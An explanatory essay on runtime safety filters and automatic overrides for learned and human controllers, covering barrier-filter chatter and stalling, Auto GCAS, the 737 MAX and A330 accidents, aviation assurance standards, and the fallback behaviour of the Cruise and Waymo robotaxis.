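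The drone swung back and forth near the boundary by 16.3 cm on average. When the filter instead minimised its corrections over the next ten steps, the swing fell to 3.6 cm. This requires the filter to simulate the policy's upcoming commands. If the simulation is wrong, the flight may be less smooth, but the safety constraints are unchanged and the proof still holds. Penalising rapid changes of command would also have reduced the swinging, but it would have interfered with safe, fast manoeuvres.

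This experiment supports Jäger and colleagues' view that filters which optimise online can chatter, at least when they look only one step ahead. Chattering also matters for safety because, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out, engineers may have measured the model's errors during slower manoeuvres, and rapid alternation can then push the errors beyond the assumed bounds.

### Safe but stuck

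A filter can keep a robot safe but stop it from ever reaching its goal. Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly and its policy always heads straight for a goal at the origin. A round obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at (3, 0), and the robot is at (4, 0), on the edge of the obstacle farthest from the goal. The policy commands a velocity straight into the obstacle. A barrier filter removes the inward part of the command, which here is all of it, so the robot stays where it is.

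Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that these filters create undesired equilibria only on the boundary of the safe set. While the filter is correcting the policy, it lets the barrier function h fall at exactly the permitted rate, γh. If the robot is at rest, h is not changing, so γh must be zero, which happens only on the boundary. For a robot like this one and a filter that weights all directions equally, the undesired equilibria are the boundary points where the policy's command points straight into the obstacle, and changing γ does not move them.

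How much this matters depends on whether the equilibrium attracts the robot. Suppose the policy commands the velocity (−x₁, −kx₂), where k sets how strongly it corrects sideways errors. If the robot is a small distance ε to one side of (4, 0), it slides along the obstacle, away from that point, at a speed of about (4 − k)ε. With k = 1, it continues round the obstacle and reaches the goal. With k = 5, the speed is negative, so the robot slides back to the equilibrium and stays there. This happens wherever it meets the far side of the obstacle within about 41 degrees of the middle. Without the obstacle, both policies would reach the goal from any starting point.

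Mestres and colleagues show that, leaving aside borderline cases, a single bounded obstacle in a plane always produces an odd number of undesired equilibria, and therefore at least one. At best, there is only one and it is unstable, so it traps the robot only from a thin line of starting points. They also construct a three-dimensional system that circles forever on the surface of a ball, whatever the value of γ. In a plane, a large enough γ prevents endless circling, but it also makes the filter act later and more abruptly, and a digital controller limits how large γ can be.

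Designers can often remove the harmful equilibria by tuning the policy and the filter together. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulated a filtered robot in three planar environments, using 512 random starting points at a time, and adjusted both the policy and the filter to bring the robot closer to the goal. In a round enclosure, the initial design had two undesired equilibria, one of which attracted the robot, and the tuned design had none that they could observe. With a single obstacle, the tuned robot reached the goal from every starting point shown. With five obstacles in a box, three equilibria attracted the robot before tuning and none did afterwards. These are simulations of a very simple robot with a linear policy, but they suggest that much of the problem comes from how the policy and filter are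 paired, and that good performance may require a policy suited to the filter even though the filter guarantees safety with any policy.

The same thing happens with real robots. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Spilling is hard to define with a formula, so the monitor was a network trained on camera images that people had labelled as spilled or not. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the policy spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and lifted the bag safely in 38%. A filter that switched to a fallback prevented every spill, but the robot then stalled without lifting the bag in 62% of trials, so the success rate was still 38%.

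Nakamura and colleagues' own filter corrected the policy's actions instead of replacing them. It also prevented every spill, and it raised the success rate to 80%. But when the network had learned only to tell spilled from unspilled, the correcting filter did no better than the switching one, because the network rated nearly all actions as equally safe until the last moment. The filter needed a graded estimate of how close the bag was to spilling. The researchers obtained this by penalising abrupt jumps in the network's output during training. The filter has no formal guarantee, and in some of the remaining stalls it had pushed the robot into positions unlike those the policy had trained on.

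### When a permissive filter costs nothing

In all these cases of chatter and stalling, the policy had learned without the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that learns with the filter in place need not lose any performance in the long run. The theorem assumes a perfect filter φ, which lets an action through unchanged if the system is certain to remain in the largest possible safe set, and otherwise substitutes an action that is certain to keep it there. If the policy trains and operates with this filter, its performance can come as close as we like to that of the best policy that never causes harm.

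The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The value V(s) of a state s is the highest total reward that a learner can expect from there, with later rewards discounted by β. For a learner with the filter it satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + β·E V(s′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and E the average over chance. The best safe policy satisfies the same equation without φ, but with the maximum taken over safe actions only. These are the same options. The filter puts out nothing but safe actions, and every safe action passes through it unchanged, so the learner can bring about all the safe actions and no others. If the filter turns acceleration towards the wall into braking, the learner can still brake or hold its speed, just as a safe driver could. Since β is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, and the two values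 are equal.

The theorem assumes that training starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter do not change. The learning algorithm must also converge, which generally requires it to try enough different actions. The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence may take.

This is consistent with the stuck robots. A robot that learns with the filter earns little reward by standing behind an obstacle, so training can lead it round. With a safe but imperfect filter, the learner can approach the best performance possible with the actions the filter allows, but it cannot recover the value of the safe actions the filter blocks. Training can therefore reduce chatter, if the reward penalises it, but cannot make up for an overcautious safe set or margin.

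Few real filters are perfect in this sense. The car facing a wall comes close, because one formula gives its largest safe set. For most larger systems, computing that set exactly is infeasible. Even with an exact safe set, a barrier filter is generally not perfect, because it corrects actions that are still safe. It began to slow the car, for example, well before braking was necessary. Early correction helped the robot arm, whose policy had already finished training. For a policy that will learn with its filter, the theorem supports using the most permissive filter available.

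Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks. The first used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than two standard training methods without a filter. The second simulated a learned fallback for up to 100 steps and accepted an action only if the car could nearly stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the resulting policies earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter. In the task of driving fast round a circle inside a square wall, they learned faster and earned clearly more, probably because the filter prevented unproductive crashes.

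These results show that the performance loss from an imperfect filter can be small, but not that it was zero, because nobody knows how much reward the best safe policy would have obtained. The tasks also favoured an override, since stopping would always make the car safe.

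## Aircraft: when an override can be trusted to take over

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre, and a manoeuvre at the wrong moment can injure people or cause a crash. Overrides in aviation have both saved lives and caused deaths, and accident investigators have explained in detail how the deaths happened.

### Six warning systems

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their bearings, fixed their attention on a target or passed out in a hard turn. Engineers call this controlled flight into terrain. It accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

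Engineers first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning cannot help a pilot who is unconscious. The systems also tended to warn too early, and annoyed pilots ignored them or switched them off.

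A flight over Arizona in May 2016 shows the first problem. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a student pilot blacked out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Two cockpit warnings sounded and the instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times, without effect. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

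Auto GCAS is a runtime-assurance system in which a human pilot takes the place of the learned policy. Its monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and its fallback controller flies the recovery. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force adopted it much later because an analysis of accident data had stopped the programme. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. Mapes added them and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all.

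### Preventing collisions comes third

Airman Magazine lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, meaning the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. The second is not to interfere with low flying, air combat, weapons delivery or close formation flying. The third is to prevent collisions.

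The system's purpose ranks third among the requirements because pilots rarely need rescuing. Suppose a pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flights. A system that wrongly took over once in 1,000 flights would then produce a hundred nuisance interventions for every rescue, some of them a few metres from another aircraft. Pilots can also turn off Auto GCAS, as they did with some of the warning systems, and it cannot rescue anyone while it is off. The second requirement therefore helps to achieve the third.

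### Waiting for the last moment

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial navigation, which tracks movement from the aircraft's own accelerations. It scans the map ahead of the aircraft and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points. It also continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. If that path is about to meet the profile, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. This is the method of simulating the fallback while the system runs, with the terrain profile as the boundary of the constraint set.

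To find out when Auto GCAS should act, AFRL had pilots dive at the ground at many angles and pull out when they no longer felt comfortable. They generally did so with about 1.5 seconds to spare. The team set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of available reaction time remained. Air Force Magazine describes the pilots' 1.5 seconds as time from impact, but the figures make sense only as time left before it would be too late to recover.

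A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an F-16 dives at 30 degrees and 800 feet per second, about 545 miles an hour, and so loses 400 feet of height every second. A 5 g pull bends its path upwards with a net acceleration of roughly 4 g, along a circle of radius 800²/(4 × 32.2), or about 5,000 feet. Levelling out uses 5,000 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 670 feet of height. An aircraft at that height is 1.7 seconds from impact but has to begin its recovery at once.

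| Moment in the 30-degree dive | Height above ground |
|---|---|
| Pilot pulls out with 1.5 seconds in hand | 1,270 ft |
| Auto GCAS acts with 0.8 seconds left | 990 ft |
| Auto GCAS acts with 0.25 seconds left | 770 ft |
| Last height at which a 5 g pull works | 670 ft |

The calculation leaves out the time needed to roll upright, but it shows the gap the designers used. A pilot who means to pull out will have done so by 990 feet, so if the aircraft is still diving at that height, the pilot almost certainly isn't going to pull out. Auto GCAS therefore doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted.

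The height needed to level out depends on the dive angle, which is why the designers based the trigger on time rather than height. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, levelling out takes about 2,500 feet. A trigger set at 1,000 feet would act too late for that dive, and one set at 2,500 feet would prevent low flying. Even so, the F-22 programme kept the automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scan with a preset height, which was simpler to fit.

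Acting so late leaves little room for error. With 0.25 seconds left, the aircraft in the example clears the ground by about 100 feet, so the combined error in the map, the position and the predicted pull-up must be smaller than that. A conscious pilot can add to the margin by pulling harder. The first pilot saved by Auto GCAS pulled 7 g and levelled out roughly 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery would have.

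### The record so far

Flight testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. If real emergencies resembled the tests, that would put the failure rate below about one in 560 with 95% confidence. The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014.

In the latest count, from 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures, and some of its text dates from before mid-2019, so the true number may be higher by now. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

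The system's developers compiled these counts, and in some cases the pilot might have recovered unaided. But an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has very little chance of recovering, and a saved aircraft returns with a recording of what happened. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. The count of rescues can't confirm this estimate, because it leaves out the crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent.

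More air forces now want the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, and the US Navy will put it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. Taiwan pressed the United States to speed up delivery after one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight computers, which engineers must convert to a partly digital design before the system can be installed, and that completion has slipped from 2026 to 2028. Giving an override a way to operate the controls of an older machine can be harder than providing the safety logic.

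A recovery that is safe for one hazard may also create another. Pulling up to avoid the ground can carry an F-16 into an aircraft above it. AFRL therefore developed a second system for mid-air collisions, which chooses among nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down, and coordinates them with the other aircraft over a data link. That system must also avoid steering an aircraft into the ground. Burns told Air Force Magazine that her team was working on a combined version, which has to set priorities when the two systems' commands would conflict.

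### When the override was wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. They tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle seemed too high. Boeing meant MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling, not to rescue the aircraft, but it was an override in the sense that it moved the stabiliser without a command from the crew.

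MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators (KNKT, 2019), MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 in an earlier version of the design. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the column, which stops automatic nose-down trim on older 737s, did not stop it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

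The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 could have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down by using two cutout switches in the cockpit. A different crew had done so the day before, on the same aircraft with the same fault, and landed safely. But the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, and Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did use the switches in March 2019, but according to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, they then could not trim the aircraft by hand. Shortly before the crash, the electric trim came back into use and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people.

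The second case involved much better sensors. On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes. According to the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011), the flight-control computers compared three angle-of-attack values. When one jumped away from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, they accepted it as real. The computers then responded to a stall that was not happening by pitching the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

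The captain pulled back at once, but at first this had no apparent effect. The aircraft lost 650 feet before it recovered, and a few minutes later it dived again, less steeply. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling. The flaw in the logic had stayed hidden for a long time. The investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft.

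| | What it relied on | What it could do | How the crew could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | GPS, inertial navigation and a terrain map | One roll and a 5 g pull, then control returns | Override or disable it |
| MCAS, original version | One angle-of-attack sensor | Push the nose down repeatedly while the reading stayed high | Trim switches, for five seconds; cutout switches, with the loss of electric trim |
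| A330 stall protection | Three angle-of-attack sensors | Push the nose down briefly | No immediate way; the controls responded once the false command ended |

Redundant sensors protect an override against a broken sensor only if the logic that compares them is right for every pattern of failure. MCAS needed redundant sensors, but the A330 had three and still accepted false data, because its rule for combining them failed when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart.

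What the override does when it is wrong seems at least as important. A false alarm from Auto GCAS would normally pull the aircraft away from the ground, while false alarms from the other two systems pushed it down. The A330 had seven miles of air below it, but the 737s had just taken off and had very little. Persistence also matters, because a crew could have recovered from a single mistaken push by MCAS. The danger came from MCAS repeating the push while the crew kept correcting it.

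In both accidents the pilots also had better information than the override. They could see the horizon and compare instruments, while the software acted on one false reading. An unconscious F-16 pilot has less information than the override. Crews therefore most need to be able to stop an override when its sensors have failed, and they must be able to do so quickly, even if they have never seen the fault before. The proof for a verified override does not cover sensor failure, because it assumes that only the policy can be wrong.

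The repairs addressed these points. By the time the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in 2020, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. It could act only once for each high reading, and only weakly enough that the pilots could counter it with the control column. Airbus rewrote the A330's algorithm.

With such limits on false alarms, pilots may accept even an override that takes over for the rest of the flight. AIN's *Emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) describes the first real emergency use of Garmin's automatic landing system, on a twin turboprop near Denver. The system engaged by itself when cabin pressure fell too low. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were still conscious, but they chose to let it land the aircraft because of the ice, cloud and mountains around them.

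### A standard for functions nobody can verify

In all these cases the primary controller was a human or conventional software. Aviation's software rules were not written for learned controllers. The main standard, DO-178C, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in a neural network's code can be traced to a requirement, so the usual evidence is unavailable. The alternative is to accept that the network may behave unexpectedly and make sure that this cannot affect the aircraft's safety.

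In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions". It places a monitor and a safe alternative around the complex function, as Simplex does. A 2021 edition widened the scope to aircraft systems generally. According to Cofer, the goal was for the FAA to accept the monitors and architecture as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could keep improving the complex function without having the aircraft recertified.

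Cofer describes four things a monitor can check: whether the network's inputs resemble its training data, whether its internal activations show a pattern linked to poor performance, whether its outputs stay within bounds, and whether the aircraft is approaching danger. Only the last measures the hazard directly. A check on inputs, for example, can flag an unfamiliar runway image that is harmless and miss the network's error on a familiar one.

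Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, tried the approach on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the steering followed that estimate. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance, one from GPS, one from inertial measurements and one with classical image processing. At each moment, software selected the monitor with the highest confidence and commanded the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. The engineers generated the selection logic from a formal specification, with a proof that it was correct.

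The slow setting was meant to avoid nuisance interventions. If the monitor predicted that the aircraft might leave the pavement before it could stop, slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave both the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates. To provoke failures, the engineers ran one network, trained only on morning images, at four in the afternoon and another, trained only on afternoon images, at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations covered only a few chosen faults, so they show that the mechanism works but don't provide a failure rate.

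Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because GPS measures nearly the same thing as the camera. The monitor also only has to determine whether the aircraft will stay on the pavement, which takes less precision than steering along the middle. The fallback was to stop, which an aircraft can't do once it takes off. The project's next problem was collision avoidance in the air, and the design included a conventional avoidance function to take over from the network.

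### Networks that stand in for tables

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, had a trusted fallback before it had neural networks. Its designers calculated the best advice, such as a weak or strong left turn, for a very large number of encounters in advance and stored the results in tables. The tables took up about two gigabytes, too much for some flight computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate them in a few megabytes.

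A network trained to imitate the original tables can differ from them on inputs nobody has checked. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a method for proving properties of such networks over whole ranges of inputs. They proved several of the properties they tested and found inputs that violated others. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, use this kind of analysis to determine when the system should switch from the network to the tables. They divide the possible encounters into small boxes and check each box before deployment. The network decides in flight where they can show that its advice is acceptable compared with the tables. Elsewhere, a stored portion of the tables takes over.

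This arrangement avoids Cofer's difficulty because the monitor only has to look up which box the aircraft is in, and the fallback is the logic that the network imitates. The guarantee covers only the specific network that was checked, so engineers must repeat the box-by-box check whenever they retrain it. The memory saved depends on how many boxes pass, and with a poor network most of the tables would have to be kept. The method is unlikely to extend to tasks such as taxiing by camera, because an image has far too many inputs to divide into boxes and no table of correct answers exists.

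### Learned pilots in real fighters

The most ambitious flights have relied on human safety pilots instead. The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force rebuilt so that its computers can imitate other aircraft or hand control to experimental software. Agents trained with machine learning began to fly it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots in the cockpit could disconnect the agent but did not have to during the dogfights. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, later rode in the aircraft while it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

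By July 2026 the work had moved from this research aircraft to ordinary F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit, in a programme called VENOM. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), announced that an AI agent had controlled one of them in flight. According to NEWSru.co.il's *ВВС США испытали F-16 под управлением искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the kit leaves the fighter's core software unchanged, the first flights in June tested only the equipment, and a pilot on board can take back control with one switch. Humans still make any decision to use weapons.

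A pilot can notice problems that nobody thought to specify and is a capable fallback controller. But a pilot needs time to notice an error, decide what to do and reach for the switch. That time is available at high altitude but may not be close to the ground, and Auto GCAS exists because human reactions there were sometimes too slow. The lack of disconnections in the dogfights is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it is not much evidence about whether the pilots would have caught a sudden failure. Hobbs and colleagues advise that runtime assurance should add to some existing confidence in the primary controller, not replace it, and the same caution applies when the monitor is a person.

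## Cars and robots: when stopping is not safe

A car can nearly always stop, so makers of driverless cars use stopping as the fallback. When the software detects a fault or a situation it can't handle, it stops the car in its lane or pulls over. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this term overstates how safe the state is. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available.

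In the earlier braking examples, a stopped car stayed safe indefinitely. Hsu and colleagues assume this only for a static environment, and a road isn't static. Suppose a car stops in a freeway lane just past a bend, and a driver coming up behind at 30 m/s (67 miles an hour) first sees it from 100 metres away. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and travels 45 metres in that time, which leaves 55 metres for braking. Stopping at 6 m/s² would take 75 metres, so the driver hits the stopped car at √(30² − 2 × 6 × 55), or about 15.5 m/s. Stopping on the shoulder would have been much safer, but the car has to keep moving to get there, possibly across other lanes. The software therefore has to choose among several ways of stopping, and it can choose badly if its information about its surroundings is wrong.

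### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman reconstructed the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it; braking now would avoid her |
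| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, as it pulled over. The manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, but the car had been in a safer state before it moved. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure. The fallback worked as intended, but it started from a state in which its designers would never have wanted it used, so the fifth condition for a verified override did not hold.

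A much cruder check, for loss of traction, limited the harm. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and made a front wheel spin, and the software responded by slowing the car. Otherwise, the car might have continued for as much as 100 feet. The traction check worked without any information about what was under the car. The perception software never classified the pedestrian's legs, although a side camera had them in view throughout.

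The learned part of the system had made a separate mistake. Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. A better prediction model might have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her, but it would not have made it safe to drive off afterwards.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues it should have waited for them, and suspects its designers wanted it to clear the lane quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn so much public criticism. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so they would remain stopped after a similar crash (Fortune, 2023). California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons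 was that the company had not disclosed the second movement at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### When every car asks for help at once

Waiting for a human can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

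An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. If 20 staff take 30 seconds over each request, they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. A test on a single car would not reveal this delay, because it depends on many cars needing the same staff at once.

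Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving them in a particular order. That is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. Even if each car stops safely, the stopped fleet may be dangerous, particularly if it blocks an ambulance.

Waymo eventually suspended the service, had the cars park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began telling the cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively. This change reduces use of the fallback by relying more on the driving software, the opposite of what Cruise did after its crash. Both companies' changes seem right to me only if the software can tell the two situations apart, since a car should proceed carefully at a dark traffic light but stay still after an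 unexplained impact.

### Closed freeway lanes

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers thirteen cases in which Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones they should have stayed out of. In April 2026 cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the entries to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes put avoiding other freeway hazards first.

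A monitor that only predicts collisions would not have helped much. A closed lane is often emptier than the open ones, so a path into it looks safe until workers or machinery come into view. To reject that path, the monitor must correctly detect the closure from cones and signs or use an up-to-date list of roadworks.

Waymo's June update improved how its cars recognise construction zones, made them slow down when they might be inside one, and changed their priorities, but it did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that on 6 November a Waymo also tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately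 holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market.

The recall that followed covers all 4,488 cars and, for now, keeps them off freeways. This narrows what Hsu and colleagues call the operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers have designed a system to work. The restriction is dependable because cars that stay off freeways don't have to recognise construction zones there, but it rules out every freeway trip to prevent a small number of dangerous ones.

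A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. Waymo had already fixed the fault in software. As in the Cruise crash, the cars left a stop too early, so a stopped car needs a sound release condition, as a latched override does. Slowing down may not be enough either. NHTSA (2026) had acknowledged a recall in May of 3,791 Waymo cars that might slow for standing water and then drive into it.

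City authorities are also gaining an override. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can now order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. A car whose only fallback is to stop where it is could not obey an order to leave.

### What the crash figures measure

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles on ordinary streets by the end of June 2026. Waymo found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over those miles, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of an expected 1,026.

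These figures describe the whole system, which includes the learned driver, any onboard checks, remote staff and the company's decisions about where to operate. Like any record made with the override active, they provide little evidence about the learned driver alone, and they don't measure how often a fallback made matters worse.

The record also includes few cases that test the fallback where it matters most. Even if all 185 injury crashes had led to some post-crash manoeuvre and every one had gone well, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than one such manoeuvre in 62 goes wrong. Minor collisions provide more cases, but there is seldom a person under the car in them.

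Waymo's figures by crash type are more relevant to the question of stopping. In data to March 2026, Waymo counted 13 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 340 expected from the human benchmark. It counted 73 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 139 expected, and these made up nearly half of its injury crashes. Some may have happened because a robotaxi braked or stopped where the driver behind did not expect it. The data doesn't separate these from other rear-end crashes, though, and the total is still well below the human benchmark.

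The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't address California's complaint. A crash rate also omits closed-lane incidents without a collision, however close the workers were. Bryan Reimer of MIT pointed out in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the software keeps changing, so many of the miles come from versions no longer in use.

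### A second driver as the fallback

If stopping is often a poor fallback, a car could carry a second system that keeps driving. Nvidia announced such a design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in January 2026. The car runs two complete sets of driving software, called stacks, in parallel. One is a learned model that turns sensor data into a driving path, and the other is a conventional stack with hand-written rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described an arbiter that lets the learned stack drive where it is confident of the result and otherwise hands over to the conventional one. The CLA also requires a human driver to stay attentive as a further fallback.

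This is Simplex with a much more capable fallback, one that can slow down, follow the lane and look for a good place to stop, which would help the car beyond the bend. But this fallback is far harder to verify than a brake. Both stacks may depend on the same cameras, and a learned model can be confident and wrong, so the arbiter also needs checks that measure the hazard directly. With only two stacks, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement. If one stack chooses to swerve away from debris and the other chooses to stay out of a coned-off lane, the arbiter has to determine which hazard is worse, and Waymo's software got that kind of priority wrong.

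In December 2025, Waymo described a large learned model that generates the car's path together with a structured description of the road and its users. An onboard layer uses this kind of information to validate the path before the car follows it. Developers can therefore check a learned driver against explicit rules without building a second complete driver. However, if the description leaves out a lane closure, a check that relies on it will miss the closure too.

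Tesla relies mainly on the learned driver. In 2024 it replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a network trained on video. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, defended the approach in October 2025 by arguing that programmers cannot write certain trade-offs down as rules. His example was a large puddle on a road where the oncoming lane is visibly clear. Crossing into that lane is usually dangerous but is sensible here. This is a good argument against driving entirely by rules, but a weaker one against a monitor, which only has to reject paths from which the car could not recover. In most Teslas the fallback is the human driver, who has to notice the network's mistakes in time.

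### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Factory robots have long had a simpler last resort, which is to cut the power. An arm's brakes then lock its joints, and because the arm is bolted to the floor, it stays where it is. This works even if the computer has crashed. A walking robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting power makes it fall. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 m/s.

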